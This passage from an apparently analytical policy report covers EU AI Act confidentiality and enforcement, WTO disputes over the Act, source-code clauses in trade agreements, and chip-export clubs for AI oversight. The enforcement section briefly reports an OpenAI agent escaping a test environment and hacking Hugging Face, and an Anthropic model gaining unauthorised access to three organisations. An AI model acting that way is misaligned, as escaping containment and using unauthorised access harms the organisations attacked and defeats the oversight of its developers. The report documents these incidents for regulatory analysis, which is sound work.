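The Commission and member states may pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU if this is necessary, consistent with international and trade agreements, and covered by an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission could send the Californian company's documentation to a Japanese regulator, but only after agreeing confidentiality terms with Japan. The provision does not require the company's consent. It mentions regulatory authorities but not intelligence agencies, so an arrangement would also need to stop the regulator from passing the information on.

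The Act provides no specific compensation for a leak, so the company would have to rely on the EU treaties, which bind officials to secrecy even after they leave their jobs and make the EU liable for damage its institutions cause. The company would generally have to bring its claim within five years and prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, an actual loss, and a causal link between them.

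Such claims can succeed. In 1985, the EU's Court of Justice held the Commission liable to Stanley Adams, who had informed on his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had given the company documents that helped it identify him, and had not warned him of the danger. The court awarded him only half his losses because he had also been careless.

An AI developer suing over leaked model weights might find it harder to prove its case, especially if the Commission had made it turn off its logs. It would also have to estimate the financial value of its lost lead over competitors, and no court could recover every copy of the weights. If a national authority or an outside expert caused the leak, the developer would probably have to sue in a national court.

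The company has more protection when the Commission intends to disclose something. During formal proceedings, the Commission must give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. He says the office had been very cooperative until it sent the requests.

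Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have since provided the first test of the Act's limits. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

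Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports doubts among legal experts about how far the Commission's powers extend. The Commission can answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that developers must assess the risks of developing a model as well as of selling it. The first answer is weakened by the fact that the companies did not intend to test their models on outside systems. The second is strongest if the model was already on the market at the time.

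Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 employees in July. That is enough people to read documents and test a few models, but probably too few to examine every model above the threshold in depth.

### Whether a model is a good or a service

WTO rules apply differently depending on how the Californian company sells its model. If a customer in Lyon uses it over the internet, the company is supplying a service across a border, so the GATS applies. If the company exports a robot with the model inside, the robot is a good. Downloaded weights are harder to classify because WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether software sent electronically is a good or a service. The EU has treated it as a service, while the United States has preferred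 to leave open whether the GATT could apply.

The TBT Agreement covers only goods, so it does not apply to access over the internet. The EU did notify the WTO's TBT committee of the draft AI Act in 2021, which suggests it thought some of the rules could affect trade in goods. But that draft contained no threshold or duties for general-purpose models.

Even for the robot, the agreement probably does not cover the notification and access duties, because they regulate what the model's developer must do rather than the robot's characteristics. The WTO's Appellate Body made a similar distinction in 2014, when it found that the EU's ban on seal products was not a technical regulation, since its exceptions depended on who had hunted the seals and why.

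If a panel applied the TBT Agreement, the EU would have to show that its rules restricted trade no more than necessary. The United States could propose a threshold of 10^26 or a test of a model's actual abilities as a less restrictive alternative.

### Whether the threshold discriminates

Under the GATS, the United States would most likely argue that the threshold breaches national treatment. The EU made broad commitments on computer services in the 1990s, and these probably cover much of what AI companies sell over the internet. The Act sets the same threshold for foreign and EU companies, but the GATS also forbids identical rules that change the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers.

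When EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, the only models thought likely to exceed it came from OpenAI and Google. A French company with a smaller model could compete for the same customers without the additional duties. The seal case would support a US claim that this is discriminatory. The EU seal ban's exception for Inuit hunts did not depend on nationality, but it covered nearly all seal products from Greenland and excluded most of those from Canada and Norway. The Appellate Body found that this breached the most-favoured-nation duty.

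The EU could cite a 2005 ruling on Dominican cigarette rules. The Appellate Body rejected part of Honduras's complaint because the extra cost to the importer came from its small sales, not from foreign origin. Similarly, American AI companies fall under the stricter rules because they train large models, and the threshold also covers European companies that do so. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, a French model released in 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

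The claim would have been strongest in 2023 and gets weaker as more companies outside the United States pass the threshold. But the same growth makes 10^25 operations a poorer measure of which models are the most advanced. The largest known data centre could perform that many in under six hours at 34% utilisation. Regular updates would make the threshold easier for the EU to defend.

The AI Act explicitly treats foreign companies differently by requiring them to appoint an EU representative. But doing so costs little compared with training a frontier model, and the EU can argue that European companies are already within its authorities' reach.

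### The general exceptions

If a panel found discrimination, the EU could invoke the general exceptions in Article XIV of the GATS, which allow measures necessary to maintain public order, protect life or health, or enforce other lawful rules, including those on safety and privacy. The public order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. An AI system that helped people attack hospitals or make biological weapons could plausibly pose such a threat. The EU would probably not need the security exception, which has different tests.

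The EU would also have to show that no less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. It could easily defend the notice, which requires one calculation and does not delay a sale. Access to weights restricts companies more, so the Commission should be able to explain why testing over the internet would not be enough. An order keeping a model off the market would need the strongest evidence.

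Finally, a government may not apply an exception in a way that discriminates arbitrarily. The United States failed this requirement in 2005, in a case brought by Antigua over online gambling. The Appellate Body accepted that the American ban could protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. The AI Act contains no obvious discrimination of this kind, since the duties for systemic risk also apply to European developers, even those that release their models freely. The EU could still discriminate through enforcement, for example by demanding weights from OpenAI while accepting a questionnaire from Mistral for a comparable model.

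### American pressure and the European reply

The United States does not appear to have brought a WTO complaint against the AI Act. It has relied on direct pressure, much of it aimed at EU digital rules in general. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice for AI. Meta refused to sign the final code in July, arguing that it went far beyond the Act. In August, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. Chip restrictions would put pressure on European regulators by limiting the computing power available to European companies. In December, the US Trade Representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions or fees in response to EU digital rules.

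The dispute grew in July 2026. Members of Congress called for a trade investigation of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced a trade investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff on the EU (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

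Trump invoked Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that the United States considers "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". A practice can be unreasonable under American law without breaking any trade agreement, so the EU cannot protect itself simply by showing that its rules comply with the GATS.

The announcement concerned fines on technology companies, and the United States had apparently imposed no tariff over the AI Act by early December. Still, a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the Act would fit the same complaint and bring the Act into a dispute that began over search results and app stores.

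The EU says it has a sovereign right to regulate business on its territory and that its rules apply to companies of every nationality. In October, the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the first AI Act requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission sent them a month after Trump's announcement, so the threat did not stop it from using its new powers. But a request for information places little burden on a company, and the Commission has not yet fined an American developer under the Act.

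Retaliation would probably fall on industries outside technology. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (冯, 2026) quotes a trade consultant who expects European exporters with little connection to technology to suffer most. Trump had already threatened in June to put a 100% tariff on French wine over France's digital services tax. Even governments that support the Act may press the Commission to be lenient with American AI companies if their own exporters are at risk.

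## Trade agreement clauses that bar demands for source code

The AI Act lets European officials demand a developer's source code, the text programmers write that a computer translates into instructions it can run. But the EU has also promised several trading partners that it will not make their companies hand over source code, except in certain cases. Since 2018, a growing number of trade agreements have included a clause barring such demands. The exceptions to these clauses determine which officials may inspect a foreign company's source code, and when.

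### Where the clauses came from

Trade negotiators wanted to stop forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company give up know-how in return for access to its market. In late 2014, for example, China adopted rules that would have required companies selling computer equipment to Chinese banks to hand over source code. It suspended the rules a few months later, after foreign protests.

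In the Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2016, the United States negotiated a clause barring demands for source code. President Trump abandoned that agreement, but the eleven remaining countries kept the clause in its successor, the CPTPP. Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei write in *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade* that the United States called its digital trade rules a new "gold standard". The EU has since put similar clauses in its own agreements. It signed the latest of these with South Korea on 10 June, according to RegFollower (2026).

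Many of the governments that exchanged these promises had little reason to suspect one another of forcing companies to transfer technology. Irion (2022) notes in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that nobody has accused the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States of doing so. They include the clause anyway, partly to set a standard for later negotiations with other countries.

Copyright and trade secret law already protect software, but the clauses go further by covering all source code that a company from the other country owns, whether or not it is secret. The clauses are promises between governments, so a company normally cannot enforce them itself and has to persuade its own government to complain.

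### Five versions of the clause

The table compares two agreements that the United States helped to write with three by the EU.

| Agreement | Software covered | Are algorithms mentioned? | Access for regulators and courts | Security exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 (2018) | Mass-market software, except for critical infrastructure | No | None stated, except in patent matters | Broad: whatever a member considers necessary |
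| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada), Article 19.16 (2018) | All | Yes, if expressed in source code | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Broad, as in the CPTPP |
| EU–UK, Article 207 (2020) | All | No | Courts, tribunals and competition authorities; regulators enforcing laws on the public safety of online users | Modelled on the WTO's |
| EU–Singapore, Article 11 (in force 2026) | All | No | Regulators, police, courts and certification bodies, to enforce laws with a legitimate public aim | Separate exception in Article 20 |
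| India–EU, Article 9.9 (text published 2026) | All, including software inside products | No | Investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement and court cases with a legitimate public aim | Agreement-wide exception |

Four of the five clauses apply only when a government demands code as a condition for importing, selling or using the software, or for something similar. Article 207 has no such limit, so it covers any compulsory demand. The limit makes it less important that the CPTPP doesn't mention courts, because a judge who orders a company to produce code in a lawsuit is not usually setting a condition for selling the software. But a regulator that keeps a product off the market until it has seen the code is setting such a condition, and the CPTPP has no specific exception for this. It lets the regulator require changes to the code but doesn't give it a right to read the code first.

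The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem. Irion argues that the other clauses also cover algorithms written as source code, but not the underlying ideas. A footnote in the UK–Ukraine agreement confirms this reading by including algorithms embedded in source code but excluding prose descriptions of them. A government can therefore ask a company to explain how its software works even where it cannot ask for the code.

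The India–EU agreement has no such footnote. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, worries that European companies could therefore claim protection for the logic of their systems in any form. That argument would probably fail, because a written explanation is not source code under any ordinary meaning of the term. Kushe's stronger point is that the India–UK agreement expressly lets authorities make a company keep its code for an investigation, while the India–EU agreement lacks this provision.

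The EU–Singapore agreement is the most accommodating to AI regulators. According to EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the clause, the agreement's non-exhaustive list of legitimate aims includes safe AI, cybersecurity and public security. Competition authorities can also demand code if the demand is proportionate and targeted.

### American practice since 2023

In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for proposals on source code and data flows in the WTO's negotiations on electronic commerce, saying it needed room to regulate AI and other digital technologies. The text that most of the negotiating governments settled on in July 2024 contains no source-code clause. The withdrawal did not affect the source-code clauses already in force in the USMCA and the US–Japan agreement.

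New Zealand also stopped negotiating such clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in algorithms and training data (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*).

The American change of position did not last in bilateral deals. The trade agreement that the United States signed with Malaysia in October 2025 forbids Malaysia from requiring American companies to give access to source code as a condition of doing business there, but it does not place the same duty on the United States. Malaysia had made a similar promise to the other CPTPP members, so the agreement gave American companies a protection that Japanese and Canadian companies already had. It suggests that the Trump administration wants to limit foreign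 governments' access to American code while remaining free to demand such access itself, though one agreement does not establish a general policy.

### How trade officials narrowed the draft AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission was about to publish its proposal for the AI Act. The draft gave "full" access to the source code of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to the independent auditors who check some systems before sale and to the national authorities that supervise products on the market.

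On 9 April, the Commission's trade department sent a note to the digital policy department asking it to bring these provisions into line with the EU–UK agreement, which had applied for little more than three months. The trade officials wanted to delete the word "full" in both places, to let auditors see code only when assessing whether a high-risk system met the rules, and to require everyone who saw the code to keep it confidential. The Commission made all the requested changes before it published the proposal later that month.

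Luca Bertuzzi reported this in Euractiv in 2023, in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, using internal documents that Irion had obtained through a freedom of information request. *Digital Trade Rulez*, an issue of the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, reproduces the details of the note. Irion had asked the trade department for its legal assessments of the clause in June 2022 and received some of what it held, according to the correspondence published as *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*. The note may have been released in response to that request.

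Jones and colleagues, including Irion, conclude that the EU had to reduce its regulatory ambitions. The note is good evidence that the clause changed the proposal, but the change was modest, since auditors and authorities kept their access where they needed it. Parliament and the member states then negotiated the law for almost three years, so the 2021 note cannot fully explain the final version. Under that version, national authorities can see a high-risk system's code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient.

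The episode shows how such clauses work. European officials anticipated the problem and changed the draft themselves, so the British government did not have to complain. The public learned of the change only two years later.

In April 2023, an organisation asked the European Commission for its trade department's correspondence on the AI Act. The Commission withheld two documents entirely and parts of two others, arguing that disclosure could weaken its position in trade negotiations. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* records that the Commission released most of the withheld material in September 2024, after the AI Act had become law.

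### A request to a London developer

Suppose the AI Office is investigating whether a London company's model helps users break into computer networks. The company owns its software. The office demands five things, and the company asks the British government to object under Article 207.

| Item | Is it source code? | Is the demand likely to be lawful under Article 207? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Yes | Probably, under the public safety exception |
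| Model weights | Probably not | Yes, unless a tribunal defines source code broadly |
| Hyperparameters | No, if supplied as a list | Yes |
| Compute logs | No | Yes |
| Live test interface | Not if officials only use it | Probably |

The training code, the program that feeds data to the model and adjusts its weights, is plainly source code, so the demand needs an exception. The AI Office cannot use the exceptions for courts and competition authorities, but Article 207 also allows a regulator to demand source code under laws on "the protection of public safety with regard to users online", if safeguards prevent unauthorised disclosure.

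The EU would argue that the AI Act is partly a safety law, that people use the model online, and that the Act's confidentiality rules provide the safeguards. The United Kingdom could answer that the exception protects internet users, whereas the victims here would be the organisations under attack. The EU probably has the better argument, because those organisations' staff and customers also use online services, but the wording is not conclusive. Irion and Burri (2024), in *Digital Trade*, describe Article 207 as allowing investigations by regulatory bodies in general, which is broader than its text.

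If the exception did not apply, the EU could turn to the agreement's general exceptions, which set the same necessity test as the GATS exceptions. It should therefore try documents and outside testing before demanding code. The necessity test will be harder to pass if confidential computing can one day prove the relevant facts without revealing the code.

A model's weights are data that another program reads, whereas source code is text that someone writes and a computer translates into instructions. But Jones and colleagues warn that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code and that some also call machine-learning models "code". A tribunal that adopted this broader usage might treat weights, and perhaps even training data, as source code. It would then have to apply the same exceptions to them as to the training code.

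Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses, such as the number of layers in the model or the size of each adjustment during training. A developer that keeps them in a file alongside its source code could argue that the file is part of the code. The AI Office can avoid that argument by asking for a list of the values instead of the file.

Compute logs record which chips ran, for how long and how hard. Software produces the logs, but they are not source code, so these clauses do not cover the reporting duties on training runs, including the American proposal of 2024 and the EU's notification rule. Trade secret and data protection law still apply to the logs.

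Irion, like Jones and colleagues, worries most about the test interface. Developers usually let other programs communicate with a model through an application programming interface (API), which is written in source code. Irion concludes that the clauses protect APIs from government demands. In an earlier study, Irion (2021) warned that WTO source-code proposals could obstruct regulators' live connections to risky systems and researchers' access to data from large platforms.

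This seems to confuse using an interface with reading its code. Any paying customer can query a model through an API without seeing the code behind it, and the AI Office could do the same. A demand for the API's own code would be different. A rule that every developer build its API to a published standard might be different too, although Article 207 bars demands for the transfer of or access to code, not instructions about what software must do. The risk is worth removing because even the least intrusive tests need an interface.

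Article 207 and similar clauses would not protect code owned by an American company, such as a developer in San Francisco, because the EU has no agreement of this kind with the United States. A London subsidiary of an American company might qualify for protection if it does substantial business in the United Kingdom and owns the code itself.

### Checks before sale and investigations afterwards

Suppose the EU required every developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations to deposit its training code with the AI Office before selling the model in Europe, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. This requirement would be much harder to defend than the request to the London company.

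The public safety exception in Article 207 does not require a regulator to be investigating a specific case, so the EU could try to rely on it. But Irion reads exceptions of this type as covering only individual cases after a product is on sale. Article 207 mentions certification before sale only to confirm that the agreement's general exceptions may apply. The EU would then have to explain why it needed every developer's code when it could test the models and ask for code only where the results were worrying.

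Under the USMCA, a similar rule would probably fail. The agreement's exception requires a "specific" investigation, inspection or examination, which describes an inspection of one company better than a duty on all of them. A regulator could still plan a series of inspections, perhaps including one of a model not yet on sale, and the text does not require it to suspect a violation first. The EU–Singapore agreement is more permissive because it lets certification bodies see code where this is necessary to check compliance. Under the CPTPP, a government that made access to code a condition of continued sale would have to rely on the general or security exceptions, even when investigating a single company.

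Targeted access to code can be very useful. Irion gives the example of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which American academics found the part of the software that the company used to cheat in tests of its diesel cars. But they already knew what they were looking for. Code deposited by dozens of AI developers would be a valuable target for thieves, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit could not read most of it.

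### Whether the exceptions are enough

Critics say that the clauses obstruct routine audits. Kushe argues that the India–EU agreement allows access only after an investigation or case has begun, even though lending or medical software may cause harm before anyone notices. This reading is probably too narrow, because the processes listed in the agreement include inspections and examinations, which do not necessarily require a suspected violation. The criticism is more accurate for the USMCA, which requires a specific process, and more accurate still for the CPTPP.

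EDRi doubts that even the better exceptions would protect governments in a dispute, citing a count that found governments succeeded in only 2 of 48 attempts to use the general exceptions in WTO cases. But the count covers only measures that another government thought worth challenging. Several of those failed because they treated foreign companies worse than domestic ones, so an audit duty that applied equally to all companies would have a better chance. EDRi also worries that officials may avoid demanding code for fear of a dispute, and what happened to the draft AI Act gives this concern some support.

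The critics' case is strongest for conventional software, where the rules for refusing a loan, for example, may be written in the code. A large language model's behaviour depends much more on its weights than on its code. Jones and colleagues note that a thorough audit may require access to a model's weights, its internal activity and information about its training. For frontier AI, the lack of a definition of "source code" is a bigger problem than the wording of the exceptions. If the term has its ordinary meaning, regulators can obtain most of what such an audit requires without an exception, but if a tribunal extends it to weights, data and APIs, even basic testing may need one.

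The clauses also affect who can carry out audits. Most of the exceptions are for public authorities, and EDRi objects that the exceptions leave out researchers and independent auditors. Companies can still give outsiders access voluntarily. But a law that required developers to open their code to accredited private auditors could breach these clauses, unless the auditors counted as certification bodies or acted for a regulator.

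### Whether the clauses stop forced transfer

Defenders argue that the clauses give software companies confidence to sell abroad, and that the exceptions leave room for genuine regulation. The exceptions in the newer agreements do leave room for specific investigations, but the CPTPP has no exception for regulators.

The evidence that these clauses prevent forced transfer of source code is weak. China, the country that companies complain about most, opposes such a clause at the WTO, and the large Asian trade agreement it joined in 2020 has none. EDRi argues that governments that extort source code will continue to do so regardless of trade agreements. Jones and colleagues also find little compelling evidence that the clauses protect companies better than existing law.

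Still, a clause could matter when a government that has accepted one considers a new demand for source code. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Indian officials had proposed making smartphone makers share source code for security testing, although the government disputed the report. Under the India–EU agreement, a blanket demand of this kind on European companies would have to fall under an exception. China has applied to join the CPTPP and would have to accept its clause. Most Favoured Nation observes that digital trade rules often commit countries to what they already do, so their value lies in stopping a later government from changing the policy. That benefit is real but hard to measure, because nobody can count the demands that governments decided not to make.

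Both sides have interests in the dispute. Technology companies strongly support the clauses, and consumer groups commissioned or helped fund some of Irion's research.

### Two ways to change the rules

Jones and colleagues wrote their proposals for the British government, but most would suit any country. They would prefer to drop the source-code clause and rely on the trade-secret articles that many trade agreements already contain. Governments would promise to protect companies' source code from being accessed or used in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices", but would explicitly exclude regulation that addresses harms from AI. Companies would enforce this protection themselves under the other country's law.

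Relying on trade secret law would have an advantage for AI developers that the paper does not stress. It can protect weights and hyperparameters, which are often more valuable than the training code and which source-code clauses probably don't cover. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement depends on foreign courts, and a company facing a demand from the Chinese government may not expect much help from a Chinese court.

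If governments want to keep the clause, Jones and colleagues propose changing it as follows:

- Define source code narrowly and state that APIs are not covered.
- Allow checks carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator or court, so that private auditors can take part.
- Allow laws that give workers, consumers and researchers information about AI systems, including in mediation and arbitration.
- Confirm that existing exceptions in copyright and trade secret law still apply.
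- Add a broad exemption for AI regulation, modelled on the one for personal data in the EU–New Zealand agreement.

The narrow definition would help most with the request to the London developer. It would remove the doubt about the test interface and, if it also excluded weights and logs, leave only the training code in dispute. Allowing outsiders to carry out checks on a regulator's behalf would help an office with few staff, which could then hire experts without arguing about their legal status.

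The broad exemption is riskier because it is easier to abuse. The EU–New Zealand agreement lets each side adopt the data protection measures "it deems appropriate". If an AI exemption used the same words, a government could demand a competitor's code and call the demand a safety measure, and the other side would have little basis for a challenge. The American position on the WTO security exception has the same problem. A better exemption would let regulators demand code for a stated safety purpose, but require them to explain why other evidence was insufficient, keep the code confidential and treat domestic and foreign companies alike.

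## Clubs of countries that share chips and rules

Source-code clauses spread because governments accepted them as part of larger trade bargains. Some researchers want to spread AI oversight in a similar way, with chips as the reward. Only countries that adopted and kept to agreed oversight of large training runs could buy advanced AI chips. Heim and colleagues call this a "club approach". It would address the main weakness of unilateral rules, because a developer who moved to a country with lighter rules would find fewer chips there. The United States and its allies could start such a club because they control the manufacture of the best chips.

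### Three designs

Heim and colleagues suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons.

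| | FATF-style body | Certified countries | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments that accept review by their peers | A core of like-minded countries, then others | The chip-supplying countries and compliant buyers |
| Common rule | Providers identify large customers and keep records | Licences for large models, their developers and data centres | Agreed safeguards for frontier training, plus chip tracking |
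| Who checks | Experts from other members | The new organization checks national regulators, which check companies | An international AI agency |
| Penalty | Public listing, which makes suppliers wary | Loss of chips and of export markets | Loss of new chips |
| Who may join | Any country | Any country that passes | Any country the agency finds compliant |

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations. Reviewers compare a country's laws with the recommendations and judge whether the laws work in practice. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and those with the most serious weaknesses, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list".

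The FATF cannot fine countries, but its lists work because banks ask more questions of customers from listed countries and sometimes turn them away. IMF economists Kida and Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The United Arab Emirates went onto the grey list in 2022 and got off it two years later by tightening its supervision. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

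An international body for AI compute could begin without a treaty, but its lists of non-compliant countries might have less force than those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Thousands of banks react to the FATF's lists, each for its own reasons, whereas a few governments control exports of advanced chips, so the penalty for being listed would depend mainly on the US government's decisions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that banking rules work through banks, while a company that trains models on its own machines uses no intermediary.

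Trager and colleagues' design has a stronger penalty. Members would stop selling chips to uncertified countries and ban imports of products that depend on AI developed in those countries. A German company could not sell a hospital scanner to members if it had trained the scanner's diagnostic model in an uncertified country. Customs officers would struggle to detect this by inspecting the scanner, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

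To be certified, a country would have to write these bans into its own law. Trade with a country that broke the agreement would then stop automatically unless members worked to prevent it. Normally, punishing a violator takes political effort, which each member would rather leave to the others. The drawback is that if one large market left, others could follow.

The common rule in this design is also quite broad, as it would require licences for models trained with more than roughly 10^24 operations (which 760 H100s could perform in about 45 days) and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Trager and colleagues expect the model threshold to change over time. National regulators would supervise domestic companies, so international staff would not need to see a developer's secrets. A country without a capable regulator could ask the new organization to monitor them instead.

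There is a precedent in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar the airlines of countries that do not.

Belfield's proposed agreement relies on chips alone and needs only five suppliers to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant. A registry would record who owned the chips, initially using reports from just six companies (NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). A country that lost access could regain it by complying. Stockpiling would not help it for long, since new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. The agreement would leave nearly all other chip trade unaffected, because it covers fewer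 than one in 400,000 of the chips produced.

### When a country prefers lax rules

Heim and colleagues worry that some governments will offer light rules to attract data centres, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. Belfield calls such places "compute havens". A small example with invented numbers shows when a government gains from offering light rules.

Suppose countries A and B compete for data-centre business worth 10 units a year. If both are strict or both are lax, each gets 5. If only one is lax, some customers move there to avoid oversight, so it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each lax country also causes harm worth 2 to itself and 2 to its neighbour, because dangerous models can do damage across borders. The table gives A's result first.

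| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A is lax | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains 3 units of business by being lax and suffers 2 units of extra harm, so it comes out 1 ahead whatever B does. B is in the same position. Both therefore choose lax oversight and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been strict. A country would choose strict oversight on its own only if it expected its own laxity to do it more than 3 units of harm. Governments that doubt AI is dangerous will expect less harm.

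Now suppose that a club refuses chips to lax countries, and that this costs each of them 4.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

Strict oversight is now 3 units better for a country whatever the other country does. Any penalty above the 1 unit a country gains by being lax would be enough if the club were certain to impose it. But the club may not find out about lax oversight, so the country must also expect a high enough chance of being caught. With a penalty of 4, the chance of losing the chips must be more than one in four.

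The club fails if another supplier sells adequate chips without conditions. Suppose the rival's chips make up for 80% of the loss, reducing the penalty from 4 to 0.8. If B is strict, A gets 5.2 by being lax and 5 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 0.2 by being lax and nothing by being strict. Both countries therefore choose lax oversight again and end up with 0.2 each, less than they would have had without a club. The club's chipmakers also lose two customers.

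In this example, the club breaks down once the rival can replace more than 75% of the chips' value. But a government that expects no harm from being lax gains the full 3 units by doing so, and would leave once the rival could replace more than 25%. The club would therefore first lose the governments that worry least about AI, whose behaviour it most needs to change.

Heim and colleagues concede that a club can work only while the United States and its partners keep their lead in chips. The lead looks safe for the next few years, but Chinese chips only have to be good enough for what a country wants to do. A country that mainly runs trained models for its own population can manage with weaker chips than one that hosts frontier training, so a Chinese offer would tempt it sooner.

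### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have formed several groups around chips and sensitive technology, but none of these groups makes access to chips depend on how a country oversees AI.

| Arrangement | Participants | Main content | AI safety or reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | 42 countries, including Russia | Common lists of weapons and sensitive goods | None |
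| Chip-tool controls, 2023 | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Licences for chipmaking machines | None |
| American AI Exports Program, 2025 | American companies and foreign buyers | Packages of chips, models and software | Cybersecurity only |
| US trade deals, 2025 | Malaysia, Cambodia | Support for US export controls | None |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by June 2026 | Secure supply chains | None |
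| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Ten governments | Protection of sensitive AI technology | None reported |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in 2026 | G20 members, if they agree | Human control of AI | Disclosure of risks and incidents; independent checks |

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the export-control group that Western countries had run during the Cold War. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. They notify one another of some refusals, but another member may still approve the same sale. Some other export-control groups have a "no undercut" policy against this.

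Wassenaar is also poorly suited to controls aimed at China. Its founding document states that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". New controls need consensus, so Russia can block them. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not a member. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* adds that Wassenaar's controls miss remote access because they apply to shipments of hardware and disclosures of documents.

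The United States therefore coordinated its chip controls outside Wassenaar. In early 2023 it reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, but the three governments never published the text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some advanced chip-printing machines in September. When the United States extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from these two countries and about 30 others. The exemption worked somewhat like a club benefit, because Japan and the Netherlands had adopted controls and could keep making their own licensing decisions. The controls restrict who can make chips but don't regulate how anyone trains AI.

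The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes sales. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes its next phase, in which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a package of hardware, models, cybersecurity and applications. The order requires exporters to follow US export controls, but it does not require the buyer's government to supervise AI development.

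The draft chip rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 came closer to exchanging chips for promises. According to Fudan University's account of press reports, purchases of fewer than 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest requirements. For purchases of more than 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. These conditions would have protected the chips and raised money for American industry, but not required safety tests.

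Some individual companies do face reporting conditions. In November 2025, the department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, on the condition that the companies meet security and reporting requirements. These requirements were meant mainly to keep the chips from unauthorized users.

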